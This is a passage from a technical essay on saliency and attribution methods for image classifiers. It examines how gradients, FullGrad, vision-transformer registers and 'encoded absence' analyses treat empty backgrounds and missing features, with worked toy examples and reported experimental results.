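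Their method, InputIBA, first fits an ordinary bottleneck to a deep layer. It then searches for a pixel mask that, with noise in the masked places, produces the same distribution of deep features. Finally, it fits a second pixel mask, using the first as a starting assumption. In this last stage's formula, a pixel that the first mask passes completely adds nothing to the information term, while a pixel that it blocks adds as much as in the original IBA. The resulting map is sharper, but it still depends on what the deep bottleneck passed. If that bottleneck passed the hull and blocked the water, nothing in the final stage favors restoring the water.

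Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models for Attribution*, add noise directly to the pixels and don't need a deep layer. One network learns how much noise each pixel value can take before the classifier can no longer identify the class. A second network, a denoiser, learns to recover what the noise has hidden. A pixel's score is the sum of the denoiser's errors over all noise levels, from complete noise to the level the first network set for that pixel.

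They tested the maps on 1,000 ImageNet photographs by starting from noise and inserting the original values in order of their scores. To reach the required confidence, such as 90%, their method needed 2.5% of the values, Zhang and colleagues' method 13.2%, IBA 16.5% and integrated gradients 99.5%. The test measures how few values are enough to reach that confidence, so the other 97.5% may still include many that the classifier uses.

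In another test, on a dataset with exact outlines of the objects, only 51% of the values that the new method ranked as most important lay on the object, though this was the best result among the seven methods. The other 49% may be background that the classifier relies on or errors in the map, and the test does not show which.

With the denoiser, constant backgrounds again get a score of zero. The added noise does not depend on how much a pixel varies in the dataset, so it would put bright specks in the dark corner of an MNIST digit. If specks harm the classifier's prediction, the first network has to keep noise out of the corner. But the corner is black in every image, so an ideal denoiser trained on the dataset makes no error there at any noise level, and the corner's score is zero however much the classifier depends on it. In an even sky, the denoiser can infer a pixel from its neighbours,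 which lowers the score there too.

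## What does a network compute from regions that carry no information?

A denoiser can predict a dark corner perfectly without any information about the classifier, but the classifier's weights determine how strongly the class score depends on that corner. The plain gradient, the list of slopes that Simonyan and colleagues used to make their maps, is computed from those weights. It doesn't use a baseline, replace pixels or multiply by pixel values, so a zero in it is a property of the network at that image. On constant backgrounds, the gradient is sometimes zero and sometimes large.

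### Filters over a flat region

A convolutional filter is a small set of weights. At each position in the image, it multiplies the pixels in a window by these weights and adds up the products. On a row of pixels, the filter (−1, +1) gives

h_i = x_{i+1} − x_i.

This is an edge filter, because its output is large where the brightness jumps. In a flat region of brightness c, the output is c − c = 0, whether the region is black, grey or white.

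The slopes cancel too. A pixel in the middle of the region is the right-hand pixel of one window, with weight +1, and the left-hand pixel of the next, with weight −1. If the class score simply adds up the filter's outputs, its slope with respect to that pixel is 1 − 1 = 0. This is still true with an additive constant and a ReLU, because the two windows contain the same values, so either both neurons are active and their contributions cancel, or both are inactive and contribute nothing. The score really is insensitive to the pixel, since making it slightly brighter would leave the score the same.

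However, the score is insensitive only to small changes inside the region. Suppose the first two pixels of the row (0.2, 0.2, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7) belong to a dark plane and the other three to the sky, and the class score is the sum of ReLU(h_i − 0.1), which counts only jumps larger than 0.1. The score is 0.4, all from the jump between plane and sky, and the slopes are (0, −1, 1, 0, 0), so two of the three sky pixels get zero. But if the whole sky darkens to 0.2, the jump disappears and the score falls to 0. The score therefore depends on the sky's brightness, but the gradient is nonzero only along the plane's outline. A bird that brightened the fourth pixel by 0.3 would also raise the score by 0.2, despite the zero slope there.

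The filter (0.5, 0.5) measures brightness by averaging two neighbours. In a flat region where every pixel has value c, its output is c, and an interior pixel's slope is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Because the weights don't cancel, every pixel of an even sky gets the same nonzero slope. If a first layer contains both filters whose weights cancel and filters whose weights don't, the sky's slope depends on how the later layers weight them.

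Cancellation also requires the later layers to weight neighbouring outputs equally. If the next layer multiplies the outputs of two neighbouring edge filters by 0.8 and 0.3, the pixel they share has a slope of 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. Cancellation also fails if the filter moves two pixels at a time, because each pixel then falls in only one window and the slopes alternate between −1 and +1. In both cases the edge filter still outputs zero throughout the flat region at any brightness. The slopes are nonzero because each one measures the effect of changing a single pixel while the others stay the same.

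*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) analyzes a network with one 3-by-3 filter, a ReLU and a sum over all positions. Nine windows cover each interior pixel, and the output's slope with respect to that pixel is the sum of the filter weights that belong to active windows. In a uniform region all nine windows are in the same state, so every pixel has the same slope, which is zero if the windows are inactive and the sum of all nine weights if they are active. Near an edge, some windows are active and others aren't, so the slopes differ from pixel to pixel. This explains why even a random filter produces maps that look like the output of an edge detector. The paper suggests only tentatively that something similar happens in deeper networks.

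### Background that guided backpropagation filters out

Guided backpropagation produces much cleaner backgrounds than the plain gradient. It backpropagates gradients as usual but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* replaced the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and found that the guided backpropagation maps hardly changed.

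Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) proved in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that in a convolutional network with many random filters and one hidden layer, guided backpropagation approximately reproduces the input image, whichever class it is supposed to explain. About half of the random filters respond positively to any given patch, and the average of those filters resembles the patch. Guided backpropagation adds them up with positive weights only, so their sum also resembles the patch. The plain gradient adds up the same filters with positive and negative weights, which gives random noise.

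Trained filters reproduce less of the image than random ones. The first layer of VGG-16 consists largely of edge detectors, so Nie and colleagues expect it to filter out most patches without edges. They tested this on a photograph of a tabby cat by loading the trained weights up to a certain layer and leaving the rest random. The more convolutional layers had trained weights, the less of the image appeared in the saliency map. Loading trained weights into the final, fully connected layers made almost no difference.

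A dark background on a guided backpropagation map shows that the convolutional filters didn't respond to it, and this response doesn't depend on the class being explained. When Nie and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that VGG-16 classified it as a "busby", the gradient map changed considerably but the guided backpropagation map barely changed.

The plain gradient is often far from zero on backgrounds. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, found many active background features in every convolutional layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10. A gradient can reach a background pixel only through active neurons, so these activations explain the speckled maps. In an ImageNet photograph of a lighter, even the uniform background received large gradients. Kim and colleagues think small gradients in the upper layers grow as the backward pass multiplies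 them layer after layer.

To test whether the background activations matter, they outlined the objects in 100 correctly classified images and switched off the background's activations in random order, repeating this 50 times. On average, the correct class stayed ahead of the runner-up throughout. This is good evidence that the background was unnecessary in most of these images, but weaker evidence that the network didn't use it, since the lead could have shrunk a lot without disappearing.

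Their own method, RectGrad, gives clean backgrounds by design. At each layer, it multiplies each neuron's activation by its gradient and passes gradients back only through the neurons with the highest products, which were the top 2% in most of their comparisons. A large background could therefore score zero even if its many weak contributions add up to a substantial effect.

### Weights that training never changes

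For a dataset-constant pixel, the slope can be an accident of how training began. In a fully connected layer, each neuron has its own weight for every pixel. Gradient descent changes the weight from pixel i to neuron j by

change in w_ji = −η × δ_j × x_i,

where η is the learning rate and δ_j is the slope of the training error with respect to the neuron's sum. If the pixel is 0 in every image, the product is 0 in every step, and the weight keeps the random value it had at the start.

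The corner of the four-pixel image could have got its weight of 3 this way. Another training run might have started that weight at −1 and kept it there, which would change the corner's slope but not the score of any four or nine.

In a larger network, the corner's slope is a sum over many such weights. An MNIST network like that of Kindermans and colleagues has 1,024 first-layer neurons, so each corner pixel has 1,024 untrained weights. If these weights have a standard deviation of 0.05 and the class score has a slope of about 0.1 with respect to each neuron, the corner's slope has a typical size of 0.05 × 0.1 × √1024 = 0.16 and is equally likely to be positive or negative. Pixels under the pen strokes start with weights of the same size, and training doesn't guarantee that their slopes end up larger. The corner can therefore be among the brightest parts of a gradient map, while gradient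 × input gives it exactly zero.

The slope of the network's output with respect to a corner pixel correctly predicts how a speck of dirt there would change the output, but no image in the data has such a speck. The pixel's untrained weights can't have helped the network tell the digits apart, because they were multiplied by zero in every image.

Weight decay, a common addition to training, reduces the problem by multiplying every weight by a number slightly below 1 at each step. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay setting of 0.0005, that number is 0.99995, so an untrained weight falls to 61% of its starting value after 10,000 steps and to less than 1% after 100,000. The slope then approaches zero, and the network becomes insensitive to the speck. Whether a dark corner gets a near-zero gradient can therefore depend on a training setting unrelated to the digits.

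### Constant pixels that act as biases

If a pixel has the same nonzero value c in every image, its weight changes during training. Each update is −η × δ_j × c, where η is the learning rate and δ_j is the gradient of the loss with respect to neuron j's sum. This is c times the update to the neuron's bias, the constant added to its sum. Training can't separate the effects of the weight and the bias, because each adds a constant amount to the sum across all images.

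Suppose a neuron needs an offset of 1 and one of its inputs is a pixel whose value is always 2. If the bias and the pixel's weight both start at 0, plain gradient descent raises the bias to 0.2 and the weight to 0.4, so the pixel supplies 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 of the offset. Setting the pixel to 0 removes that 0.8, which can change the prediction even though the pixel carries no information about the class. A region with zero mutual information can therefore be necessary for the prediction, which contradicts step 3 of the earlier argument more directly than the lamp example did.

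The usual preparation of MNIST creates many such pixels, because it stores black as about −0.42. Each constant pixel then contributes (−0.42)², or 0.18, times as much to a change in the neuron's offset as the bias does. A dark margin of 100 such pixels contributes 18 times as much as the bias. During training, a neuron's weights on these pixels all shift by the same amount, but their random starting values remain, so the margin's slopes consist of a shared part plus noise.

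Removing such a margin can change the network's output considerably. The margin provides a constant that an ordinary bias could have provided just as well, so it would be misleading to conclude from this change that the network recognises digits by their margins.

### Shared weights and repeated training

Convolutional networks use the same filter weights at every position. Even if the corner is black in every training image, the filters applied there are trained on the strokes elsewhere, so the first layer has no untrained weights for the corner. If someone adds a bright dot there, an edge filter responds to it as it would to a dot in the middle.

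The problem can return if a fully connected layer follows the convolutions. That layer has separate weights for the features in the corner, and those weights stay untrained if the features are always zero. Networks that average each feature over all positions before the final layer avoid this, because their final layer has no weights for particular positions.

Kim and colleagues replaced the upper left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with the same random patch of 10 by 10 pixels and trained a new convolutional network on these images. Its test accuracy was 73.1%, compared with 74.6% without the patch. The gradient on the patch was clearly nonzero, even in the inner 8 by 8 pixels, where the first layer's windows lie entirely inside the patch.

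They conclude that networks fail to filter out irrelevant features and that the resulting slopes are noise. The first conclusion is well supported, though they don't explain why it happens. A plausible reason is that silencing a constant signal does little to reduce the training loss, since later biases can cancel it. The second conclusion is more debatable, because the slopes may accurately describe how the class scores would respond if the patch changed. The slopes are noise only for someone who wants to know what separates the classes in CIFAR-10.

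Training the same kind of network repeatedly is one way to separate the accidents of training from what the networks have in common. In *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand trained 30 copies of ResNet18 on photographs from ten ImageNet classes, each from a different random start. The copies were almost equally accurate, at 87.4% to 89.1%. For each photograph, the researchers averaged the 30 gradient maps and calculated how much the individual maps varied around that average. Their signal-to-noise ratio is the overall size of the average map divided by that of the variation.

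The ratio for this network was 0.59, so the variation was about 70% larger than the average map. Across three architectures and two datasets, the plain gradient scored between 0.44 and 0.59. SHAP scored lower, between 0.25 and 0.42, and only GradCAM, which scores features deep in the network, exceeded 1. Wider layers raised the ratio, while greater depth and nonlinearities such as the ReLU lowered it. When all copies began with the same weights and differed only in other random choices during training, a similar test gave 0.83 instead of 0.69, so both the starting weights and those other choices contribute to the variation.

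These measurements cover whole photographs and convolutional networks, so they don't isolate constant pixels or untrained weights. For an always-zero pixel in a fully connected network, the derivation above predicts an even lower ratio, because the slope is random with an average of zero and so contains no signal. Averaging 30 maps would still leave noise of about 1/√30, or 18%, of the variation.

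Averaging over many networks would thus bring the corner's saliency close to zero. Woerl and colleagues recommend averaging for researchers who want to learn about the data, such as which features of a tissue sample predict a tumour's growth. Someone who has to approve one particular classifier needs to examine it alone, because its response to a dirty corner is real and averaging it with 29 other networks would hide that response.

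### The part of the output that comes from biases

So far a constant pixel has behaved like a bias. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, use the same equivalence in the other direction. For a ReLU network, they show that

f(x) = Σ x_i × ∂f/∂x_i + Σ b_n × ∂f/∂b_n,

where the first sum runs over the pixels and the second over the biases. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling all pixel values doubles the output, and it follows that the gradient × input scores add up to the output. To include the biases, Srinivas and Fleuret treat each one as the weight of an extra input that is always 1.

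In the four-pixel example, the pixels account for 2 of the class score and the additive constant for 1. The one-variable network that levels off at an input of 1 can be written as 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Its slope at an input of 2 is zero, so the outer constant accounts for the whole output of 1, which integrated gradients attributed to the input. Both attributions are correct, but integrated gradients explains the change in output from an input of 0, while the other attribution identifies the terms that produce the output at an input of 2.

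A convolutional layer adds the same bias at every position in the image, so the contributions of its biases to the class score form a map. Suppose a brightness filter has a bias of 0.2 and the class score is the sum of its outputs. In a black region, each position contributes 0.2 to the score. Gradient × input gives the region zero because its pixels are 0, but the bias map is 0.2 at every position. Srinivas and Fleuret's saliency method, FullGrad, combines the gradient × input map with the bias maps from all convolutional layers, so it can give a black background a nonzero score without a baseline.

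FullGrad's final processing can set the background's scores back to zero. It takes the absolute values in each map and rescales them so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1. If a bias contributes 0.2 everywhere in the background and 0.5 everywhere on the object, the rescaled map has 0 for the background and 1 for the object. The background then appears to have contributed nothing to the class score, even though it did contribute.

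The division of the output between pixels and biases also depends on the encoding, as gradient × input scores do. With black stored as −1 in the four-pixel example, the pixels account for −1 and the constant for 4. Srinivas and Fleuret prove that a map with D numbers can't in general record both the local slopes and the exact output, because a linear function of D pixels has D weights and one constant.

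In a test on VGG-16, blackening the pixels that FullGrad scored lowest in ImageNet photographs changed the output less than blackening those that competing methods scored lowest, as expected if FullGrad's pixels were unimportant. But blackening tests can't detect mistakes on backgrounds that are already black.

Networks differ greatly in how much of their output comes from biases. In *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, Grabska-Barwińska (2020) set all biases to zero in more than 20 ImageNet classifiers, and most of them stopped working. The exceptions were older networks such as AlexNet and VGG-16, which lack batch normalisation. Batch normalisation subtracts a running average from each feature and rescales the result, so the average acts as an additional bias. Srinivas and Fleuret observed that these hidden biases are often much larger than the explicit ones.

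For a photograph of a gazelle, ResNet-50 gave the correct class a score of 18.3. The pixel part of the decomposition added up to 1.12, so the biases accounted for about 94% of the score. A gradient × input map of this network therefore leaves out most of the score it is supposed to explain, wherever in the image the bias contribution arises.

Grabska-Barwińska then retrained ResNet-50 without biases and recovered more than 99% of its performance. As in the ship example, the original network used its biases heavily but didn't need them. In the new network, the pixel part equals the whole class score. The signed maps became more accurate, but the best maps that ignore signs improved little, and she concludes that a good explanation doesn't require a complete decomposition. Gradient × input still assigns zero to pixels stored as 0 in the new network.

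### Background patches as storage

Vision transformers can use an empty background for computations that have little to do with its pixels. In each layer, every token collects information from the other tokens, weighted by attention. An extra token, the class token, gathers a summary of the whole image. Maps of the class token's attention to the patches often serve as saliency maps, and many of them show high values on a few isolated background patches.

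Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, studied these spots mainly in the largest version of DINOv2, a 40-layer vision transformer trained without labels. The network represents each patch as a token, a list of numbers whose overall size is measured by its norm. The tokens at these spots had unusually large norms. At the output, most patch tokens had a norm below 100, but 2.37% had a norm above 150. These outliers emerged around layer 15, after about a third of training, and only in the three largest of the six model sizes.

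The outliers appeared mostly where a patch closely resembled its four neighbours, often in uniform backgrounds and near the image borders. Darcet and colleagues trained linear models to predict various things from a single token to find out what the tokens contained.

| What the linear model predicts | Normal patch token | Outlier token | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch position, accuracy | 41.7% | 22.8% | – |
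| Pixels of the patch, error | 18.38 | 25.23 | – |
| Class on ImageNet, accuracy | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |
| Type of aircraft, accuracy | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
| Type of car, accuracy | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |

Outlier tokens contained less information about their own patch than other tokens did, and more about the image as a whole. Their advantage in whole-image information was small on ImageNet but very large for aircraft and cars. A token from a patch of empty sky could be used to identify the type of plane almost as well as the class token.

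Darcet and colleagues propose that large networks learn to recognise redundant patches and reuse their tokens to store and process information about the whole image. The linear models alone don't prove this, because a token can contain information that doesn't affect the output. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which they added a few blank tokens, called registers, whose starting values the network learns and whose final values it discards. In networks trained with registers, the outliers among the patches disappeared. A single register was enough to remove them, and the information they had held moved to the registers. In one comparison, a linear model identified aircraft with 73.3% accuracy from an outlier and 71.1% from the register that replaced it.

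The normal patches kept about as much information about their position and pixels as before, and performance on most tasks stayed the same or improved slightly. The largest gain was in finding objects without labels. On one set of photographs, the success rate of a DINOv2 network rose from 35.3% to 55.4%. The rate for OpenCLIP, a network trained on images and captions, fell from 38.8% to 37.1%.

If this account is right, the network uses the background patch's place in the sequence for storage and discards much of what its pixels contained. Erasing the patch's token in layer 20 could then remove information about the plane. Changing the sky from light blue to a slightly darker blue might do almost nothing, because the patch would be just as redundant and could still be used for storage. A patch full of leaves would be less likely to be used this way, but the network could then use another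 piece of sky.

The two kinds of map can therefore disagree without either being wrong, because a patch may have a near-zero score for its pixels and a high one for its token. Even high attention doesn't guarantee a large contribution. Darcet and colleagues found that in OpenCLIP, the step that prepares information for other tokens filtered out the outliers, so a token with high attention could pass on little of what makes it unusual.

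*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis et al., 2026) repeated the analysis on 5,000 ImageNet photographs and confirmed part of this account. In the largest DINOv2 model, outlier patches were about 2.5 times as likely as normal ones to lie in areas with little information. But outliers also appeared in small versions of OpenCLIP and DeiT3 (which is trained with labels), so model size alone doesn't explain them.

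A later paper separates high attention from large norms, which the original paper had treated as one phenomenon. In the second-largest DINOv2 model, a patch that dominated the attention map did not have an unusually large norm. A spot on an attention map is therefore not enough evidence that the network stores anything there. The later paper's criterion also has a weakness. It counts the 2% of tokens with the largest norms as outliers, so it finds outliers in every network, even if none of the norms is unusually large.

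*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) adds the extra tokens to a finished network instead of training it with them. In a DINOv2 network, using more than one such token instead of one made a negligible difference. The paper also replaced the combined effect of four trained registers with that of a single constructed token, and the two effects were similar (cosine similarity 0.834, where 1 means the same direction). It concludes that registers may mainly hold large activations. That would be a more modest role than storing and processing various facts about the image, and it would make the background patches less important than the aircraft results suggest.

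Registers are now standard in some designs. *ViT-5* (2026) includes four in every version of its network and reports clearer attention maps than an older model's. It attributes the improvement mainly to combining registers with a new way of encoding positions, so the comparison doesn't show how much the registers contributed. In networks with registers, a dark background on an attention map is easier to interpret in one respect, because the registers can hold image-wide information that background patches might otherwise hold. But the map still shows attention to tokens, and a patch's token can contain information from elsewhere in the image even if its norm is ordinary.

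## When is an empty background evidence for a class?

An empty patch of background can also be evidence for a class because of what is missing from it. The dark gap at the top of an open 4 is evidence for "four" because a stroke there would make the digit a 9. The corner is just as dark, but it is dark for every digit, so it doesn't help distinguish them.

### The gap at the top of a 4

Evidence from an empty background appears on a saliency map if the method compares the image with other images from the dataset. With those images as references, the gap in the four-pixel example scores 1 for the class "four" when the image is a four and −1 when it is a nine.

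The SHAP library's maps of real digits also show the gap's effect. Its project page gives another example, the blank middle of a zero, which is just as black.

Two other analyses suggest that the gap matters in more than a few hand-picked images. *Variable selection with false discovery rate control in deep neural networks* (2019) searched for the pixels that a network needs to tell MNIST fours from nines. The search picked the same four regions at every setting, including the upper middle, where the loop is open in a four and closed in a nine. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) reports strong positive scores between the top branches of ten different fours, at slightly different positions each time. These scores come from integrated gradients, which gives black pixels a score of zero when the baseline is black, so the baseline must have differed from black in the gap.

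### Searching for what must stay absent

A program can look for something that would change an image's class if added, instead of scoring the pixels already there. Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations based on the Missing*, call this a pertinent negative, a term from medicine. For example, a patient with a cough, a cold and a fever could have flu or pneumonia, and the absence of chills and sputum points to flu.

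For a handwritten digit, their method may only brighten pixels. It searches for the added light δ that minimises

c × class loss + β × Σ|δ_i| + Σδ_i² + γ × reconstruction error.

The class loss is the original class's score minus the highest score of any other class, but never less than a fixed minimum. The next two terms keep the addition small and limit it to a few pixels. The last term uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and rebuilds them. One trained on digits rebuilds unusual images badly, so this term favours additions that look like handwriting.

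On a network with 99.4% accuracy, the search turned a 4 into a 9 by adding a horizontal line, and a 3 into a 5 by adding a short line at the top. The additions changed the class in 100% of the tests, but the search keeps only additions that meet its condition for a changed class, so this figure mainly shows that it always found such an addition.

The autoencoder can help stop the search from choosing changes to a constant background. Suppose an image counts as a nine if its class score for "four" is below 2. The four in the four-pixel example scores 3, so it becomes a nine only if the gap is brightened to more than half the brightness of a full stroke. Brightening the corner doesn't help, because its weight of 3 favours "four". If that weight were −3, a corner brightness of just over a third would be enough, and without the autoencoder the search would choose the corner as the smaller change.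 The pertinent negative would then be a speck that no image in the dataset contains. An autoencoder trained on the dataset would probably rebuild the corner as dark, so the speck would incur a large penalty.

A pertinent negative usually shows only part of the evidence from absent pixels, because the search looks for the smallest change that would move the prediction to any other class. It may leave out a stroke that would turn the 4 into a third digit, even though the absence of that stroke is also evidence for a 4. *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020) adds that users have to work out for themselves which class the absent pixels are evidence against.

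Dhurandhar and colleagues also ran LRP on their digits, and it left the black background neutral. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) had shown that LRP can score empty background as evidence. In that paper's map for the class "nine", a missing stroke at the upper left counts against a nine because it leaves the loop open, and a missing stroke at the lower left counts in favour. *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* explains that LRP can show such evidence only if the encoding gives black a value other than zero.

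### Neurons that encode an absence

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, define evidence from absence for any neuron in a network, including the output neurons. A neuron encodes the absence of a concept in a given image if

activation with the concept < activation without the concept,

with the rest of the image unchanged. A concept is any family of patterns that affect the neuron in the same way, such as pictures of dog snouts. For example, the output for "Irish setter" may be higher because the photograph doesn't contain the snout of another breed.

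By this definition, the class score for "four" in the four-pixel example encodes the absence of a stroke in the gap, because a stroke there would lower the score. It does not encode the absence of a dot in the corner, because a dot there would raise the score. If the corner weight were −3, the score would encode the absence of the dot too, even though no digit in the dataset has one there. The definition therefore also covers how the score depends on inputs that don't appear in the dataset.

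Such a neuron needs two ingredients. One is a negative weight on a neuron that detects the concept. The other is a source of positive activation, which keeps the neuron active when the concept is missing. Let a be the output of a detector for the strokes of an open 4 and b the output of a detector for the closing stroke, and let the neuron compute

z = ReLU(a − b).

With a = 1, the neuron outputs 1 if the closing stroke is missing (b = 0) and 0 if it is present (b = 1). Without the positive source a, the neuron would compute ReLU(−b), which is 0 in both cases. The source can also be an average over the previous layer or a bias. With a bias of 1 in place of a, the neuron outputs 1 even for an entirely black image.

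An ordinary saliency map misses the absence of a stroke because it explains a class on an image of that class. An image of a four has no closing stroke, so b is zero and, with a black baseline, the map has nothing to highlight at the gap.

A dataset reference does give the dark gap a score, so Hesse and colleagues are too broad in writing that attribution methods "by construction" highlight only features present in the image. The reference works well here because the digits are centred and the closing stroke is always in about the same place. A spaniel's snout could be almost anywhere in a photograph of a setter, so the evidence from its absence would be spread thinly over the image. Even where the score is high, the map doesn't show what is missing.

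### Images of other classes and the least activating input

Hesse and colleagues propose two remedies, which they mean as additions to the usual maps. Non-target attribution computes the saliency scores for a class on images of other classes. If the class depends on the absence of a concept, some of those images will contain it, and it should get a negative score. For "four" with a black baseline, integrated gradients gives these scores:

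| Image | Stroke x1 | Stroke x2 | Gap x3 | Corner x4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Nine | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 |

The gap's weight becomes visible even with the same baseline. The corner still gets a score of zero because no image in either class has a dot there.

The second remedy is to search for the input that minimizes a neuron's activation. Researchers usually search for the input that maximizes it, but that input leaves out whatever suppresses the neuron. The search has to use the activation before the ReLU, because the ReLU turns all negative values into zero. In the four-pixel example, the class score for "four" is lowest, at −1, when the gap is bright and the other pixels are dark.

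They first tried both remedies on a network they had built by hand, so they knew the correct answer. The network imitates a motion detector in the fruit fly, which responds to motion in one direction but is less active when something also moves the other way. This helps the fly recognise an approaching predator, whose growing outline moves in several directions at once. The network receives two video frames, and its first layer has one channel for rightward motion and one for leftward motion. The first output subtracts leftward from rightward motion, with weights of 1 and −1, and the second averages the two, with weights of 0.5.

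For the first output, the usual integrated gradients map highlighted only rightward motion, and the video patch that activated the output most also showed only rightward motion. On a video with motion in both directions, integrated gradients gave the leftward motion negative scores for the same output. The patch that activated the output least also showed leftward motion.

In a second test, a small network learned to tell whether an image contained a green pixel. Each image was 32 by 32 pixels and mostly black, with 8 to 12 red, blue or purple pixels. Half of the images also had one green pixel. As in the construction described above, the network's output for "no green" had a positive weight on a channel that detected red and blue and a negative weight on one that detected green. On images without green, the map for "no green" highlighted the other coloured pixels. On images with a green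 pixel, the map gave that pixel a negative score.

A negative score alone does not prove an encoded absence. Saliency scores are noisy, and the argument holds only if whatever replaced the concept would be neutral. The score also depends on the baseline. With a white baseline, the dark corner of the four-pixel image scores −3, yet a bright dot there would raise the class score.

Hesse and colleagues therefore also inserted the concepts and measured the effect. Adding a green pixel lowered the average output for "no green" from 0.22 to −0.11, and the total of negative scores rose from 0 to 10.44. On photographs of skin, adding a coloured patch lowered the output for "malignant" from −0.06 to −0.73, while the negative total rose from 927 to 1,469. Almost two thirds of that total was there before the patch, so the drop in the output is better evidence than the negative scores.

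### How much do ImageNet classifiers rely on absences?

To look for encoded absences in ordinary classifiers, Hesse and colleagues took each channel in the last layer before classification and found the 100 photographs that activated it most. They pasted a 48-by-48-pixel patch from another photograph into a random corner of each one and measured the average activation again. Some patches were random, some activated the channel most and some activated it least.

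| Network | Least activating patch | Random patch | No patch | Most activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 0.94 | 2.68 | 2.98 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/16) | −0.24 | −0.18 | −0.14 | −0.17 |

The least activating patches suppressed the convolutional networks' channels far more than random patches of the same area did. The effect was statistically significant in all 512 channels of VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 in the vision transformer.

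They also tested an older method that describes neurons with logical formulas, some of which contain a "not". Compared with random patches, patches showing the concept after the "not" lowered VGG19's activations only from 2.53 to 2.51. So a neuron can fail to respond to a concept without being suppressed by it.

The channel counts are weak evidence of how much the absences matter, because almost any neuron with some negative weights has inputs that suppress it, and the experiment selected the most suppressive patches available. With larger patches, some averages fell below zero, so they must have been measured before a ReLU. A ReLU would remove part of that drop before it reached later layers.

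Hesse and colleagues also tested how patches affect ResNet-50's predictions. For each correctly classified photograph, they found the most important channel and pasted its eight least activating patches along the border. The prediction changed in 84% of cases, compared with 8% for random patches. But a patch showing another breed of dog also adds evidence for that breed. When they allowed the patches to lower activations but not raise any, the rates fell to 8.2% for the least activating patches and 3.5% for random ones, so most of the 84% seems to come from what the patches added. The remaining 4.7 percentage point difference is modest, though the patches were chosen for a single channel.

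Encoded absences may matter most for telling similar classes apart. Features of one class suppressed some channels that respond to features of a related class, as with Border collies and Leonbergers. Hesse and colleagues show three such channels and say that the pattern recurred, but they don't report how often. They also hand-picked three of each channel's eight least activating patches to make the pictures easier to interpret. The full sets show that a channel can encode the absence of several unrelated things.

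### Plain skin as evidence of cancer

The debiasing experiment is more relevant to empty backgrounds. In ISIC, a collection of skin lesion photographs, coloured patches often appear beside benign lesions. A network can learn that a patch means "benign" and that skin without a patch means "malignant". Hesse and colleagues exaggerated this bias by adding an artificial patch to every benign training image and to none of the malignant ones.

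The usual correction computes the saliency scores for the correct class during training and penalises large scores on the patch. Since only benign images have patches, this discourages the network from using a patch as evidence for "benign", but it doesn't penalise the patch's effect on the output for "malignant". The extended correction also computes the scores for "malignant" on the benign images and penalises large scores on the patch, while keeping the total weight of the penalties comparable.

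The table shows the average accuracy over five training runs. In the last column, the patches are on the malignant images instead of the benign ones.

| Correction | Patches as in training | No patches | Patches swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 51% | 2% |
| Penalty for the correct class | 92% | 77% | 41% |
| Penalty for both classes | 89% | 81% | 59% |

Without a correction, the network relied almost entirely on the patches. The usual penalty appeared to fix this when the network was tested on images without patches, but the network still recognised only 17% of malignant lesions that had a patch beside them. With the extended penalty, it recognised 43%.

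A network trained with the extended penalty scored 81% on images without patches, the same as a network trained without the bias. Hesse and colleagues seem too generous in concluding that the penalty removed the bias, because the penalised network recognised 88% of malignant lesions without a patch and only 43% with one. They also chose the strength of each penalty by its results on unbiased data, which probably raised the 81% a little.

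The extended penalty still improved accuracy on swapped patches in two variations of the experiment. When only half of the training images had the bias, accuracy was 46% with the usual penalty and 64% with the extended one. For a vision transformer, the figures were 56% and 60%, a much smaller gain.

The ordinary saliency map of a malignant image is misleading to someone checking such a classifier. It may highlight the lesion and leave the skin around it dark, as one would hope, even though the absence of a patch contributed to the diagnosis. The absence of a watermark can mislead in the same way.

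### When black is a presence

Hesse and colleagues object that the contrastive explanations of Dhurandhar and colleagues treat black pixels as absence. This works for digits on a black background. But in a photograph, black pixels can be part of the object, like the skin of a killer whale, and then it is unclear whether the network relies on something black or on the absence of something else.

The objection is right about photographs. Dhurandhar and colleagues had suggested treating the most prominent pixel value in colour images, such as the median, as "no signal". In a follow-up by largely the same team, *Generating Contrastive Explanations with Monotonic Attribute Functions* (2019), Luss, Chen and colleagues explain why this fails. If an object is darker than its background, brightening its pixels towards the background colour makes the object disappear, yet the method would count this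 as adding something.

Another method defines addition by concepts. For a face, one function might measure how clearly the person wears glasses and another how clearly they have a moustache. The search may raise these values, but lowering any of them incurs a penalty, and a generative model keeps the face realistic. The absence of a moustache then doesn't depend on the colour of the upper lip. However, someone has to supply the concepts or train a model to learn them, and the method can miss an absence that the concepts don't cover.

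Even for digits, the difference between black and absent can be hard to pin down. The gap's term in the four-pixel class score is −2·x3, which is the same as

2·(1 − x3) − 2.

The first form describes a stroke detector with a negative weight, and the second describes a darkness detector with a positive weight and a lower constant. Both give the same score for every image, so no experiment on the inputs can distinguish them.

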